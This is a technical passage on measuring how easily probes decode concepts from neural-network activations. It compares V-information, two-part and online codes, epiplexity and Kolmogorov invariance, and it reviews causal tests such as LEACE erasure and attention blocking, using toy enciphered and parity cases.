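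An experiment with cellular automata shows the same gap without a secret key. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that are updated by a fixed rule based on each cell's current value and those of its two neighbours. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 steps from its starting state. The starting state determines the result, so the Shannon entropy of the result given the starting state is zero. For rule 15, which produces regular patterns, the models quickly learned to predict the result, and the measured entropy and epiplexity were both low. For rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly, and the measured epiplexity was high. For rule 30, the models made no progress, so the measured entropy was at its maximum and the epiplexity was close to zero.

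But an ordinary program can run rule 30 for 48 steps with 3,072 cell updates, which is far less work than one pass through a language model, so under the definition the conditional entropy at that time limit should be close to zero. The high measured value reflects what these networks could learn from examples rather than how long the shortest fast program takes to run.

A related experiment with rule 54 compared models that predicted the final state directly with models that could write out the intermediate states. As the computing budget grew, the measured epiplexity of the best model rose, then dropped abruptly when the second kind became better. Finzi and colleagues think the direct models had been learning more and more patterns as shortcuts, while the second kind had probably learned the rule itself, which is short but took a larger budget to find.

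They mention in a footnote that one could restrict the programs to models that a given training procedure can reach from a given architecture. With that restriction, a standard probe would not distinguish the enciphered case from the coin-flip case. Like the online code, the measure would then describe what the procedure can learn, and so would depend on the procedure.

### From datasets to activations

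High epiplexity is desirable in training data because it means a model has more structure to learn. For a probe, a short decoder is better evidence that a concept is easy to read from the activations. Finzi and colleagues note this contrast with Whitney and colleagues, who prefer representations with low surplus description length.

Finzi and colleagues also caution that epiplexity measures how much structure a model learns, and that this structure may be irrelevant to a particular task. *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance* (2026) tests a stronger claim, that the measured amount of structure explains how well probes do on data unlike their training data. It distinguishes epiplexity as defined from the quantity that experimenters measure in its place, and both from the structure that matters for the task. Its counterexample is a pair of datasets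 in which the one with more measured structure gives less accurate probes.

*Compositional Objectives* (2026) finds a similar gap when applying the idea directly to representations. It studies an approximation to epiplexity that depends on the covariance spectrum, which lists how much the activations vary along each of their main directions. The paper constructs representations that have the same spectrum but differ in how useful they are for a task. The four test cases are a simpler example because their activations all consist of 64 independent fair bits, so any measure that ignores the labels gives the same value for written-out, parity, enciphered and coin-flip.

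## Whether any measure is independent of the decoder

V-information, two-part codes and the structure function all measure how well decoders of limited complexity predict a concept's labels, so we can plot them on one graph. All three depend on which decoders we allow and how we measure a decoder's length. Some conclusions hold under any reasonable choice, but they are mostly about whether activations and labels are related at all, not how easily a decoder can read the concept.

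### One graph for three measures

The graph is the structure function S(t) for *N* labelled examples, with one agreed code for decoders in place of Kolmogorov complexity.

V-information reads this curve at one length. For balanced yes/no labels and a family V of all decoders of at most *t* bits, its estimate is

Î_V = 1 − S(t)/N bits per label.

(V must also include decoders that ignore the activations, which we can ensure by giving them short codewords.)

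The two-part codelength is the lowest value of t + S(t). It is the height at which a line of slope −1 that touches the curve from below meets the vertical axis. Beyond the point of contact, a longer decoder adds at least as many bits as it saves on the labels. Achille and colleagues weight the decoder's length by β, which changes the line's slope to −β, so the two-part code is the case β = 1.

These relations are exact if all three measures use the same decoders, the same code and the same sample. In Kolmogorov's original version, where the models are sets of strings, they hold up to a small error. Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that h_x(α) + α exceeds the shortest two-part code at that level by at most K(α) plus a constant, and K(α) is roughly the logarithm of α.

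In other settings the graph is only analogous to V-information. V-information is defined on the true distribution, so it is 0 for every decoder family when the labels are coin flips. The curve for 4,096 coin-flip labels, however, falls to zero once the decoder is long enough to memorise them. At most 2ᵗ decoders have codewords of *t* bits or fewer, so for bounded losses the sampling error per label grows no faster than about √(t/N), where N is the number of labels. The curve is therefore a good guide to V-information only where decoders are much shorter than the list of labels.

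Ordinary probe families don't correspond to a length limit either. Logistic regression includes weights with infinitely many decimals, which no finite message can specify exactly, but excludes the exclusive-or of three coordinates, which takes about 17 bits to describe. Vereshchagin and Vitányi give a similar warning about their own theorems. The family of biased coins is far smaller than the set of all short programs, yet it includes biases that no program can compute. Vereshchagin and Vitányi call their results "pristine truths that hold in a platonic world" and offer them as a guide to developing similar results for ordinary statistical models.

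The online code fits the graph least well. Whitney and colleagues describe it as an area under the loss-data curve, whose horizontal axis is the number of labels and not the length of the decoder. For the weighted-vote learner, however, there is an exact inequality. If each decoder *f* has a codeword of ℓ(f) bits and a starting weight of 2^−ℓ(f), the online codelength is

−log₂ Σ 2^−ℓ(f) p_f(y₁, …, y_N),

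where the sum runs over all decoders and p_f is the probability that *f* gives to the whole list of labels. The sum is at least as large as its largest term, so this online code is never longer than the two-part code. It is shorter when several decoders work. If eight of the 64 coordinates in the written-out case held copies of the label, the two-part code would still take 8 bits and the online code would take about 5. A probe trained by gradient descent has no such guarantee, and its online code may be longer or shorter than a given two-part code.

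### Where the measures disagree

The table collects the results for the four test cases.

| Measure | Written-out | Parity | Enciphered | Coin-flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-information, logistic regression (bits per label) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| V-information, family with small MLPs and the right decryptor (bits per label) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Two-part code (bits) | 8 | about 17 | 130 | 4,098 |
| Online code, MLP trained by gradient descent (bits) | well below 4,096 | anywhere from about 17 to 4,096 | about 4,096 | about 4,096 or more |
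| Structure function, loss saved per bit filled in | 683 | 267 | 32 | 1 |
| Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy (bits) | 8 and 0 | about 17 and 0 | 130 and 0 | 2 and 4,096 |

The zero for parity in the top row comes from the family of decoders, not from V-information itself. If the two-part code also had no template for the exclusive-or, it would need about 4,096 bits for parity. With the same decoders and enough labels, V-information and the two-part code agree on whether a concept is readable at all.

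The measures disagree on the enciphered case. Once V includes the right decryptor, V-information is the same for the enciphered and written-out cases, but their two-part codes differ in length by 122 bits. On the graph, both curves are at zero by 130 bits, so readings at or beyond that point can't distinguish the two cases.

The two-part code and the trained MLP disagree about the enciphered case because only the two-part code assumes that someone supplies the key.

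Coin-flip has the longest two-part code in the table and the lowest epiplexity. The two-part code includes the bits for the labels, which epiplexity leaves out. Reporting only one of these numbers can mislead readers. Low epiplexity may mean that a concept is easy to read or that it is absent, and a long code may reflect a complicated decoder or unpredictable labels.

### The invariance theorem and its constant

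The argument for an independent measure relies on Kolmogorov complexity, which supposedly does not depend on the programming language. If so, the length of the shortest decoder depends only on the activations and the concept, and a short decoder shows that the network represents the concept.

The supporting result is the invariance theorem, which Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin discovered independently in the 1960s. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004), in *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?*, give a short proof. Number all programming languages 0, 1, 2 and so on. Let U be a language whose programs begin with *e* zeros and a 1, followed by a program in language number *e*, which U then runs. Any program in language *e* becomes a program in U with *e* + 1 extra bits, so for every string *x*

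K_U(x) ≤ K_e(x) + e + 1.

If V is another language with this property, each can simulate the other, so K_U and K_V differ by at most a constant *c* that doesn't depend on *x*. The theorem also holds for programs that receive an input, so it covers decoders that receive activations.

The constant is essentially the length of an interpreter for one language written in the other. Even a compact Lisp interpreter in Python runs to a few thousand characters, or tens of thousands of bits, though this is only an upper limit on the difference. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff quote Kolmogorov, who in 1965 expected description lengths in "reasonable" languages to differ by only hundreds of bits, which is negligible for a text the length of *War and Peace*. Choosing a particular language would remove the uncertainty, but he thought it "doubtful that this can be done without explicit arbitrariness".

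Hundreds of bits matter in the test cases, where the decoders take 8, 17 and 130 bits. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) points out that we can always reverse which of two strings is simpler by constructing another universal language, in which a very short program runs a long one. The code with a one-bit codeword for the right decryptor did this. *LT^2C^2* (2013) calls dependence on the machine "a fundamental problem" for short sequences, because any given sequence has minimal complexity on some machine.

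*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the usual reassurance that the constant may be large but is irrelevant for long enough strings. More labels make the string of labels longer, but they don't make the decoder longer. Achille and colleagues prove that if the examples are independent and the true label probabilities are computable, the expected two-part codelength lies between

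N × H(T | R) and N × H(T | R) + K(p),

where *p* is the decoder that gives the true probabilities. (They state the result for inputs, and *R* here stands for activations.) Only the entropy term grows with *N*, and it is zero in the written-out, parity and enciphered cases. K(p) is the only term that separates these cases, and it is a fixed number of bits, like the constant in the invariance theorem.

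The distinction between enciphered and coin-flip depends much less on the choice of language. Their codelengths differ by 3,968 bits with 4,096 labels, and each further label adds another bit to the gap. If two languages disagreed by a few hundred bits, the enciphered labels would still compress in both, and the coin tosses in neither. So for 4,096 labels, invariance supports the claim that the activations determine the concept, but not a ranking of written-out, parity and enciphered by how easy they are to read.

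We could also try to exclude the languages that cause trouble. The language with the built-in decryptor can simulate the ordinary one with 1 extra bit, while the ordinary one needs about 130 bits to simulate it. This asymmetry is a good reason to distrust the first language, since it contains a specific fact that the other lacks, but we can't use the asymmetry to choose among the remaining languages. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the choice of machine an outstanding problem. It shows that choosing a machine amounts to choosing an encoding scheme, and suggests that a scheme is easier to defend as natural than a machine is.

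The theorem gives even less assurance about the codes that researchers use for real probes. A universal language can match any other code to within a constant, but the reverse is false. For example, a code for the weights of linear probes can't describe a decoder for parity at any length. The theorem doesn't even cover every universal machine. The *Lecture Notes* give the example of a machine that requires its programs in unary, where the number 1,000 takes a thousand symbols. The theorem also doesn't apply to the gap of 18,000 bits between two layers of ELMo, because the code describes only one kind of MLP, even though the gap is far larger than the constant Kolmogorov had in mind.

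### What the input already contains

Even a perfect language would leave another difficulty, because a decoder with unlimited time can extract the same concepts from the input as from a layer's activations, provided that different inputs give different activations. It can compute the activations from the input by running the network, and recover the input from the activations by trying every input until one produces them. A concept's shortest decoder from the input and its shortest decoder from the activations therefore differ in length by at most about the length of a program for the network up to that layer.

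A layer's decoder for a concept may be short only because the concept is easy to decode from the input. For example, a short decoder can detect a question mark in a sentence, so a layer that copies the sentence will also have a short decoder for question marks. The informative quantity is how much shorter the decoder is when it receives the activations instead of the input.

Without a time limit, this difference can miss most of a network's computation. Suppose the enciphered case used RSA, Xu and colleagues' example, and the input included the public key. A short program could factor the key by trial division, work out the private key and decrypt the message. This would take impractically long, but Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. If a layer decrypted the message and stored the label in one coordinate, the shortest decoder would therefore shrink by at most the length of that program,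 however large the key was.

A time limit on the decoder restores the difference between the input and the layer. No fast decoder can factor the key, so a decoder for the input has to store secret information about the key, while a decoder for the layer only has to read one coordinate. With a time limit, it also matters which direction of a layer's computation is easy. Finzi and colleagues note that a function and its inverse have the same Kolmogorov complexity up to a constant, because a program can invert the function by search. When time is limited, a short program for one no longer implies a short program for the other.

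But someone has to choose the time limit. If decryption takes one second, a keyed decoder can read the concept under a two-second limit but not under a half-second limit. The same program also takes different numbers of steps on different machines. Finzi and colleagues accept that information depends on the observer and regard this as essential to their definition. The set of programs that run within a time limit is a predictive family, so the limit plays the same role as V. A time limit is easier to justify than most choices of V because a researcher can tie it to a real computing budget.

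Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff mention a measure without a fixed time limit, Levin complexity, which adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length, so each doubling of the time adds one bit. If factoring the RSA key took 2¹⁴⁰ steps, the short program would count as about 140 bits longer than it is. This replaces the choice of a time limit with a choice of how many bits each doubling adds, and someone who cares more about speed could reasonably choose a different number.

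### Reporting the whole curve

One reply is to publish the whole curve, so that nobody has to pick a capacity or a weight β. If one layer's curve lies below another's at every length, that layer has higher V-information under every length limit and a shorter two-part code, and no value of β reverses the comparison. If the curves cross, readers can see at which lengths they do.

The horizontal axis still depends on the code. If changing languages alters every decoder's length by at most *c* bits, the old curve S_U and the new curve S_V satisfy

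S_V(t + c) ≤ S_U(t) and S_U(t + c) ≤ S_V(t).

Every drop can move left or right by up to *c* bits, and the drops can move by different amounts. With *c* in the hundreds, the drops at 8, 17 and 130 bits could appear in any order.

With the whole curve, a researcher therefore doesn't have to choose a point, but still has to choose a code. They can test how much that choice matters by drawing the curves with several codes. In *Pareto Probing*, the ranking of BERT and fastText on Finnish tags changed with the measure of complexity, so the ranking depends on the measure as well as the representations. A ranking that held under many different codes would be more convincing, though researchers can't test every reasonable code.

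### Reporting only differences from a baseline

Another reply is to measure the activations and a baseline with the same code and report only the difference. The subtraction cancels any overhead that adds the same number of bits to both.

Suppose the network's input is the 64 enciphered bits, and a layer decrypts them and writes the label in one of 64 coordinates. The two-part code takes 130 bits from the input and 8 from the layer, so the layer saves 122 bits. The code that favours the right decryptor takes 1 bit from the input and 9 from the layer, so the layer seems to have made the concept 8 bits harder to read. Using the same code for the input and the layer doesn't prevent this, because changing the code affects the two decoders differently. If each length can change by up to *c*, the difference can change by up to 2*c*.

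Hewitt and colleagues suggest that their conditional method would work with MDL probing too. One decoder would receive the input alone, and a second would receive the input and the layer. With the favourable code, both take 1 bit, because the second decoder can ignore the layer. The misleading −8 becomes 0, but the result still doesn't show that the layer has decrypted the message. Similarly, with V-information, the layer adds 1 bit per label for logistic regression and nothing for a family that includes the right decryptor.

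If decoders have no limits at all, even the difference stops depending on the network. Pimentel and colleagues define the gain of a representation *R* over a stripped-down version c(R), such as a fixed vector for each word, as

I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = I(T; R | c(R)).

The two sides are equal because c(R) is a function of *R*, so subtracting the baseline gives the same answer as conditioning on it. If the activations identify the whole sentence and c(R) identifies the word, the gain is the information that the sentence adds to the word, which would be the same for every such network. In their experiments on grammatical relations, the estimated gain of BERT over fastText was positive in all eleven languages, from 0.05 bits in Turkish to 0.55 in English. These estimates differ from the true gain by the difference between the two probes' errors. If another network gave a different estimate on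 the same data, the difference would have to come from the probes' limitations.

A difference also measures only what the network has contributed up to a given layer. If the label is already in one coordinate of the input and the layer passes it on unchanged, the difference is 0, even though the label is easy to read from the layer. People who ask what a layer represents often want to know what is there, including what was already in the input.

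### Letting the network's later layers set the code

The later layers of a network are a decoder that no researcher chose for this measurement. They turn an earlier layer's activations into the network's output. We could therefore measure the length of a decoder given the weights of the later layers, so that operations those layers already perform take few bits to describe.

Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, developed a related method. They searched for a subnetwork that performs the task, which is a copy of BERT with some of its weights set to zero, instead of adding an MLP on top of BERT. They trained a small classifier on top of the subnetwork, together with a mask made of one-bit switches that specify which weights to keep. The coarsest mask has one switch for each of 72 weight matrices, and the finest has one for each of about 42 million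 weights.

For part-of-speech tagging and dependency parsing, the subnetworks were accurate with a mask of only 72 bits, while the MLP probes' accuracy fell sharply at around 20,000 bits. This held even when Cao and colleagues counted only 1 bit per MLP parameter. They also plotted the curve at 32 bits per parameter so that the comparison would not depend on one choice of precision.

The 72 bits, however, cover only part of the decoder, because they leave out the classifier. With 17 tags, its linear layer has about 13,000 weights. The comparison with the MLP probes is still fair, since they had the same kind of classifier.

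Cao and colleagues also tested whether the method finds concepts in a network that has learned nothing, by replacing all of BERT's weights with random ones. With masks over individual neurons, the subnetworks' parsing score fell from 86.9 on the trained network to 39.8 on the random one, and the MLPs' fell from 76.7 to 42.8. For recognising names, the subnetworks fell from 87.9 to 30.8 and the MLPs from 84.8 to 53.3. Tagging was the only task on which the subnetwork scored higher than the MLP on the random network, and the difference was slight, 71.5 to 69.2.

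*Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) uses the same kind of mask. These masks cover the whole network, so they don't measure how easily a concept can be read from one layer. Masking only the layers above that one would come closer to measuring this. A mask can also create a computation that the original network never performs. Cao and colleagues cite earlier work that adapted an image classifier to new tasks just by masking its weights.

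If the later layers set the code, the description length depends on those layers as well as on the activations. In the enciphered case, suppose the later layers contain the key, decrypt the activations and write the label in one of 64 coordinates. The decoder only has to run those layers and read that coordinate, so it takes about 8 bits to describe, the same as in the written-out case. If we delete the key from the later layers, the decoder takes about 130 bits again, although the activations haven't changed.

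This is a sensible answer to some questions. The owner of a coded diary can read it and a stranger can't, so it is natural to say that the owner has the information in it. The measure still depends on a decoder, but the network now determines which decoder to use. If the network enciphered the label in an early layer and no later layer could decipher it, the concept would be unavailable to the rest of the network, even though a researcher could recover it with the key from the early layers.

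This measure doesn't show where in the network the concept is. If the network decrypts in layer 8, the decoder takes about 8 bits from every earlier layer and from the raw input, because it can run the later layers to decrypt. By this measure, the input represents everything that the network computes from it. To distinguish layer 2 from layer 8, we would also have to count how many further layers the decoder runs, which is six from layer 2 and none from layer 8. That would be another limit on running time, although measured in layers of the network.

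The researcher also decides how a decoder may refer to the later weights. Suppose the later layers store the key but use it only on a different set of activations. If decoders may copy any weights, locating the key among 42 million weights takes about 25 bits, and a standard decryption routine can then use it to decode the concept. If decoders may only switch weights on and off, there may be no way to apply the key to these activations. The concept is then easy to decode under the first rule but may be impossible to decode under the second, even though the network and activations are the same.

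## Whether an easily decoded concept is the right one and is used

Suppose a short decoder can tell from a language model's activations whether a restaurant review praises the service. Someone who concludes that the model represents service sentiment may mean only that the labels take few bits to send. They may also mean that the decoder tracks service rather than something that often accompanies it, such as good food, or that the model uses this information to produce its output. Codelength measures only the number of bits. Whether the decoder tracks service depends on which reviews the researcher used, and whether the model uses the information depends on later parts of the network, which are not in the decoder's input.

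### Two concepts with the same labels

This example uses 4,096 reviews with 64 activation bits each, as in the written-out case. Coordinate 5 is 1 when the review praises the service, and coordinate 9 is 1 when it praises the food. Every review in this set praises both or neither, so a researcher who labels the reviews for service and another who labels them for food produce the same list of labels.

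When estimated from data, MDL probing and the other measures depend only on the activations, the labels and the choice of decoders. These are the same for both concepts, so no measure computed from these examples can distinguish them. For instance, the two-part code takes 8 bits for either concept, and reading coordinate 5 works exactly as well as reading coordinate 9.

If the researcher adds 64 reviews that praise only the service or only the food, and labels every review for service, a decoder that reads coordinate 5 still gets every label right, so the code still takes 8 bits. A decoder that reads coordinate 9 gets 64 of the 4,160 labels wrong, and the labels take about 477 bits even if its confidence matches its error rate. A single such review would add about 13 bits. If the researcher labels the same reviews for food instead, the code again takes 8 bits, but the decoder has to read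 coordinate 9. Both concepts have short codes, and the added reviews show which decoder matches which concept.

Separating the named concept from a correlated one takes more examples when the named concept is harder to decode. Suppose the activations contain service sentiment only in enciphered form, which takes 130 bits to decode, while food sentiment still takes 8. The shortest code for the service labels then decodes food sentiment and uses extra bits to correct the exceptions, unless the two sentiments disagree on at least about a dozen reviews. When such examples are scarce, preferring short decoders favors correlated concepts that are easier to decode.

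The added reviews separate service only from food, so the labels may still fit some other concept that nobody thought to test. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) discusses probes that Levinstein and Herrmann trained to separate true statements from false ones using activations from LLaMA, a language model from Meta. The probes worked on six datasets, but their accuracy fell sharply on negated versions of the statements, in some cases to below chance. They had apparently learned something that correlates with truth only in a narrow range of sentences.

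### When a correlate shortens the code

Two concepts more often agree on most examples than on all of them. Suppose a probe is trained to predict service sentiment, which agrees with food sentiment in 90 percent of reviews. One activation matches the service label 80 percent of the time, and another gives food sentiment exactly. If the two kinds of error are independent, a probe that reads only the service activation needs 0.72 bits per label. The best probe for these reviews combines both activations and needs 0.36 bits. When the activations disagree, it follows the food activation, so in this example minimising codelength teaches the probe to rely on the wrong concept. On reviews where food and service sentiment are unrelated, the same probe needs 1.27 bits per label, more than the 1 bit needed when guessing.

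If the researcher has labels for the correlate, the conditional V-information of Hewitt and colleagues can help show whether the activations carry information about the concept beyond the correlate. Given food sentiment as the baseline, each service label takes 0.47 bits to encode without the activations and 0.36 with them, so the activations add about 0.1 bits about service. If food and service always agreed, the result would be 0, because food sentiment would already determine the service label. A positive result doesn't show that a particular probe ignores food.

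Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, measured how much probes depend on a nuisance attribute, which is distinct from the target concept but may be correlated with it. A probe can depend on a nuisance even if its accuracy is perfect. Let the target T and the nuisance N each be 0 or 1, and compare the score T with the score T + αN, where α is between 0 and 1. The second score is at least 1 when T = 1 and at most α when T = 0, so both scores separate the classes perfectly. Only the second changes when N changes and T does not. Codelength doesn't distinguish them either, because a steep enough function for converting scores to probabilities brings it close to zero for both.

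Klein tested four pairs of target and nuisance on two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. For each pair and model, Klein trained 70 linear probes that differed in layer, training method and settings. The nuisance matched the target in 50, 70 or 90 percent of the training texts. Klein then used the probes to score texts before and after edits meant to change only the nuisance, such as rewriting what a review says about the food. Only edits that two other language models accepted were kept. Sensitivity is the average change in score divided by the gap in score between the target's two classes. A sensitivity of 1 means that changing the nuisance moves the score as far as changing the target would.

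With 90 percent agreement in training, probes that were statistically as accurate as the best one differed widely in sensitivity. Food edits moved the service score by 0.54 to 0.83 of the gap in Qwen and by 0.25 to 0.63 in Gemma. Changing the gender in a biography moved a score for "surgeon" against "nurse" by 0.09 to 0.42. Accuracy predicted sensitivity poorly, with a rank correlation that ranged from −0.61 to 0.38 across settings.

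Most of the dependence came from the training data. When the nuisance matched the target only half the time, the average shift mostly disappeared, though food edits still moved some service probes in Qwen by up to 0.28. First-person words such as "I" are about equally common in positive and negative product reviews, while negation is more common in negative ones. But when Klein made each match the target 90 percent of the time, probes for negative sentiment relied more on first-person words (median sensitivity 0.12 to 0.17) than on negation (0.05 to 0.06).

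Klein also tried choosing probes by their performance on texts where target and nuisance disagree, and included probes with the nuisance directions projected out. This lowered sensitivity in every setting, by 0.04 to 0.34, and barely reduced accuracy. The study covers only linear probes. Only 41 percent of the food edits passed the screening, so the exact figures for restaurant reviews are less certain than the general pattern.

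### Predicting activations from concepts

In *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026), ordinary linear probes on wav2vec2, a speech model, identified the speaker with 94.5 percent accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3 percent, each at its best layer and averaged over classes. These figures don't show that the speaker matters more to the model, because the two tasks differ in difficulty. The paper's encoding probe works in the opposite direction, using linear regression to predict the activations from all the concepts at once. A concept's contribution beyond the others is the increase in unexplained variance when the regression is refit without it.

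In the original model, speech sounds contributed more than speaker identity, although the speaker was easier to decode. In a copy fine-tuned to recognise speakers, removing the speech sounds made almost no difference from about the seventh of twelve layers onward, even though ordinary probes could still decode them there. The method also helped with correlated concepts. Grammatical features improved the prediction even when the regression already had a vector for each word, so word identity does not fully explain why grammar probes succeed.

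Explained variance is V-information up to a scale factor, so the encoding probe measures V-information from concepts to activations. In the written-out case, the label explains one coordinate out of 64, or 1.6 percent of the variance. In the parity case, it explains none of the variance, because every coordinate has the same average for both labels. The probe still can't separate two concepts that agree on every example, because removing one leaves the other with the same values.

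The size of a contribution also depends on how the researcher encodes the concept. When Shen and colleagues compressed their word vectors from 100 numbers to 25, the vectors' contribution fell to about 57 percent of its original size. Variance doesn't measure use, because multiplying an unused coordinate by 10 makes its variance 100 times larger without making the network depend on it. Shen and colleagues say their method is observational and can't establish causes.

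### Changing the activations

Probing studies from 2016 to 2019 produced what Barez and colleagues call a "rich catalogue" of information present in activations. To find out whether a network uses any of that information, a researcher has to change the activations and observe the effect.

The researcher first trains a decoder on one layer's activations and tests it on new examples to show that the layer contains the information. They then run the network up to that layer, alter the activations so that the decoder's answer disappears or flips, and let the remaining layers compute an output. They compare this output with the normal one, both for behaviour that should depend on the concept and for behaviour that should not. Finally, they repeat the test with a random alteration of similar size, because almost any damage makes a network perform worse. *Operationalising Representation in Natural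 Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes also checking that probes for other concepts still give about the same answers after the alteration.

Yetman describes a successful test of this kind, in which Nanda and colleagues added a vector to Othello-GPT's activations at each layer to flip a disc from "yours" to "mine". The model then predicted moves that fitted the altered board. A flip is more informative than an erasure because the researcher can predict how the behaviour should change, not just that it should get worse.

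### What LEACE removes

The most common erasure method today is probably LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), from Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023). They proved that linear decoders can do no better than predicting the label frequencies if and only if every class has the same average activations. The "if" direction has a short proof. For any convex loss, such as codelength, replacing each example's activations with its class average never raises a linear decoder's average loss. If all the classes have the same average, the decoder then gets the same input for every example, so it can't tell the classes apart.

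LEACE equalises the averages with the smallest possible change:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[x]).

W rescales the activations so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. P keeps only the directions that correlate with the labels, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Subtracting the result from the activations removes the part that linear decoders could use. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that this part is at most one direction for a yes/no concept.

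In the written-out case, LEACE sets the coordinate that holds the label to 0.5 for every example. In the parity case, it changes nothing apart from sampling noise, because the averages are already equal, and a small MLP can still decode every label. In the enciphered case, it also changes nothing apart from sampling noise, and someone with the key can still decode every label. Belrose and colleagues note that activations could contain a concept in cryptographic form. They conjecture that hiding a concept from all nonlinear decoders without destroying other information requires detailed knowledge of how the data arose.

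*Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that even a linear score can still rank the classes when its average is the same for each. Suppose the score is always 0 for one class, and for the other it is 1 nine times in ten and −9 otherwise. Both averages are 0, so the guarantee holds. But if the classes are equally common, a cut-off at 0.5 classifies 95 percent of examples correctly, and a network's next nonlinear layer could apply such a cut-off.

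Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of several language models. In LLaMA 7B, this raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. This is strong evidence that the model uses linearly encoded information related to parts of speech. It is less clear how much the model uses, because an older erasure method raised the loss to 3.24 bits per byte. Belrose and colleagues attribute the larger increase to damage to other useful features.

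Erasing one concept can also affect a correlated one. If food and service sentiment agree in 90 percent of reviews, using LEACE to erase service sentiment also reduces the food coordinate's covariance with food sentiment from 0.25 to 0.09. Erasing service sentiment would therefore change the behavior of a network that uses only food sentiment.

### When erasure has no effect

If erasing a concept doesn't change the behaviour a researcher measures, the network may not use the concept. But a nonlinear trace may have survived, another part of the network may hold a copy, or the erasure may have come after the network used the information. The measured behaviour may also not require the concept.

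In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small two-layer transformers on nested brackets such as ([{}]), where researchers can compute the relevant variables exactly. Each closing bracket must match the most recent one still open. They probed the models for depth, which is the number of brackets still open, and for the distance between two brackets in the tree that the nesting forms. The correlation between predicted and true values was 0.67 for depth and 0.35 for distance.

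Erasing the directions for depth did not reduce accuracy on widely separated pairs of brackets in the harder versions of the task. Erasing a two-dimensional subspace for distance also had no effect, although erasing a random two-dimensional subspace lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Sharma and colleagues then blocked the single attention link through which the network copies information from an opening bracket to the position where it has to close that bracket. Accuracy fell by 96.7 points, compared with 1.4 when they blocked a random link.

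These results suggest that the network finds the matching bracket through attention and does not need the decoded depth or distance. But when Sharma and colleagues removed the same kind of directions only from the vectors that determine where attention goes, the share of attention on the right bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89. They conclude that the attention mechanism probably uses the decodable information. Their probes read the output of the final block, where an erasure would come too late to affect attention.

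Another of their results shows how insensitive erasure can be. A linear probe identified the next bracket to close with 100 percent accuracy, and the network needs this information to give the right answer, but erasing the probe's direction had a much smaller effect than blocking the attention link.

Redundancy caused a similar problem when Sharma and colleagues trained the same kind of network to make verbs agree with their subjects. In three of four training runs, blocking one link in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance. In the fourth, the first layer also carried the information, so accuracy collapsed only when they blocked both. Yetman compares such cases to a house set alight by both lightning and a grease fire, where preventing only one would not have saved it. Researchers can rerun a network with the suspected causes removed separately and together, but they have to know which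 causes to try.

Pagani and colleagues, whose MDL probes had compressed frequency labels almost completely in Chronos-Bolt, also used LEACE to erase the distinction between low and high frequencies from various combinations of the model's layers. This raised the error in the forecast's main frequency from 137.7 Hz to at most 140.8 Hz. They suggest that the remaining information is nonlinear or lies in attention components that the erasure didn't reach. The test could also have shown only a small effect, because the unaltered model was accurate only up to about 25 Hz, and an output with no frequency information would have had an error of about 145 Hz.

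### Philosophical conditions on representation

Philosophers usually require more than decodability for something to count as a representation. Harding proposes three criteria: the activations must carry information about a property, the system must use this information to perform its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. Yetman gives four conditions that are together sufficient: the state carries information about a feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in producing that behaviour.

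A large enough saving from a code chosen in advance shows that a state carries information, by which Yetman means that the mutual information is above zero. Description length only partly supports the claim that the system can exploit this information. Yetman argues that if a small linear probe can learn to read a feature, a much larger network could learn to do so too. This seems right about what a network could learn, but the later layers of a trained network have fixed weights and may never compute anything like the probe's function. Measuring the decoder's length given those weights would come closer to testing whether the system can exploit the information.

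Codelength can't establish that a network uses a concept or that the concept has a causal role in its output. If a network uses coordinate 5 of a layer, setting all the weights leading out of that coordinate to zero stops the network from using it. The layer's activations don't change, so every codelength computed from them stays the same.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), a philosophy paper, explains that on Fred Dretske's account, a state carries the information that something is true only if, given the state and suitable background conditions, it is certain to be true. Such a state can't carry false information, so misrepresentation would be impossible if representing something just meant carrying this kind of information. Mutual information is less strict, since an activation can be informative about a label even if predictions made from it are wrong 10 percent of the time.

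But codelength doesn't show what the activation is wrong about. Suppose a network has the food coordinate but no service coordinate. Sending the service labels for the 4,160 reviews then takes 8 bits for the decoder and about 477 for the exceptions. The codelength is the same whether we say that the network misrepresents the service in 64 reviews or that it correctly represents the food in all of them. The network's behaviour might help us choose between these descriptions. If the coordinate determines its answers to questions about service, it makes sense to call the 64 cases mistakes about service. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue written for interpretability researchers, argues that most of their work doesn't deal with this difficulty.

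Yetman thinks misrepresentation shouldn't be a criterion. A map of Toronto that shows only the highways correctly works perfectly for a driver who stays on them, and a driver who holds an accurate map upside down will reliably get lost. Success and failure therefore depend on how the system uses a representation as well as on its accuracy. This is a good argument against inferring accuracy from success, but someone still has to settle what an activation represents before calling it right or wrong.

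### Is cheap decoding evidence of use?

One reason to treat easy decoding as evidence that a network uses a concept is that most of a network's computation is linear, as Yetman notes, citing Elhage and colleagues. Later layers can therefore easily pick up information that a linear decoder can read. The evidence is stronger if the concept was hard to decode from the input. A layer that reduces a code from 130 bits to 8 by decrypting its input is unlikely to do so by accident, and training tends to favour computations that help the network with its task.

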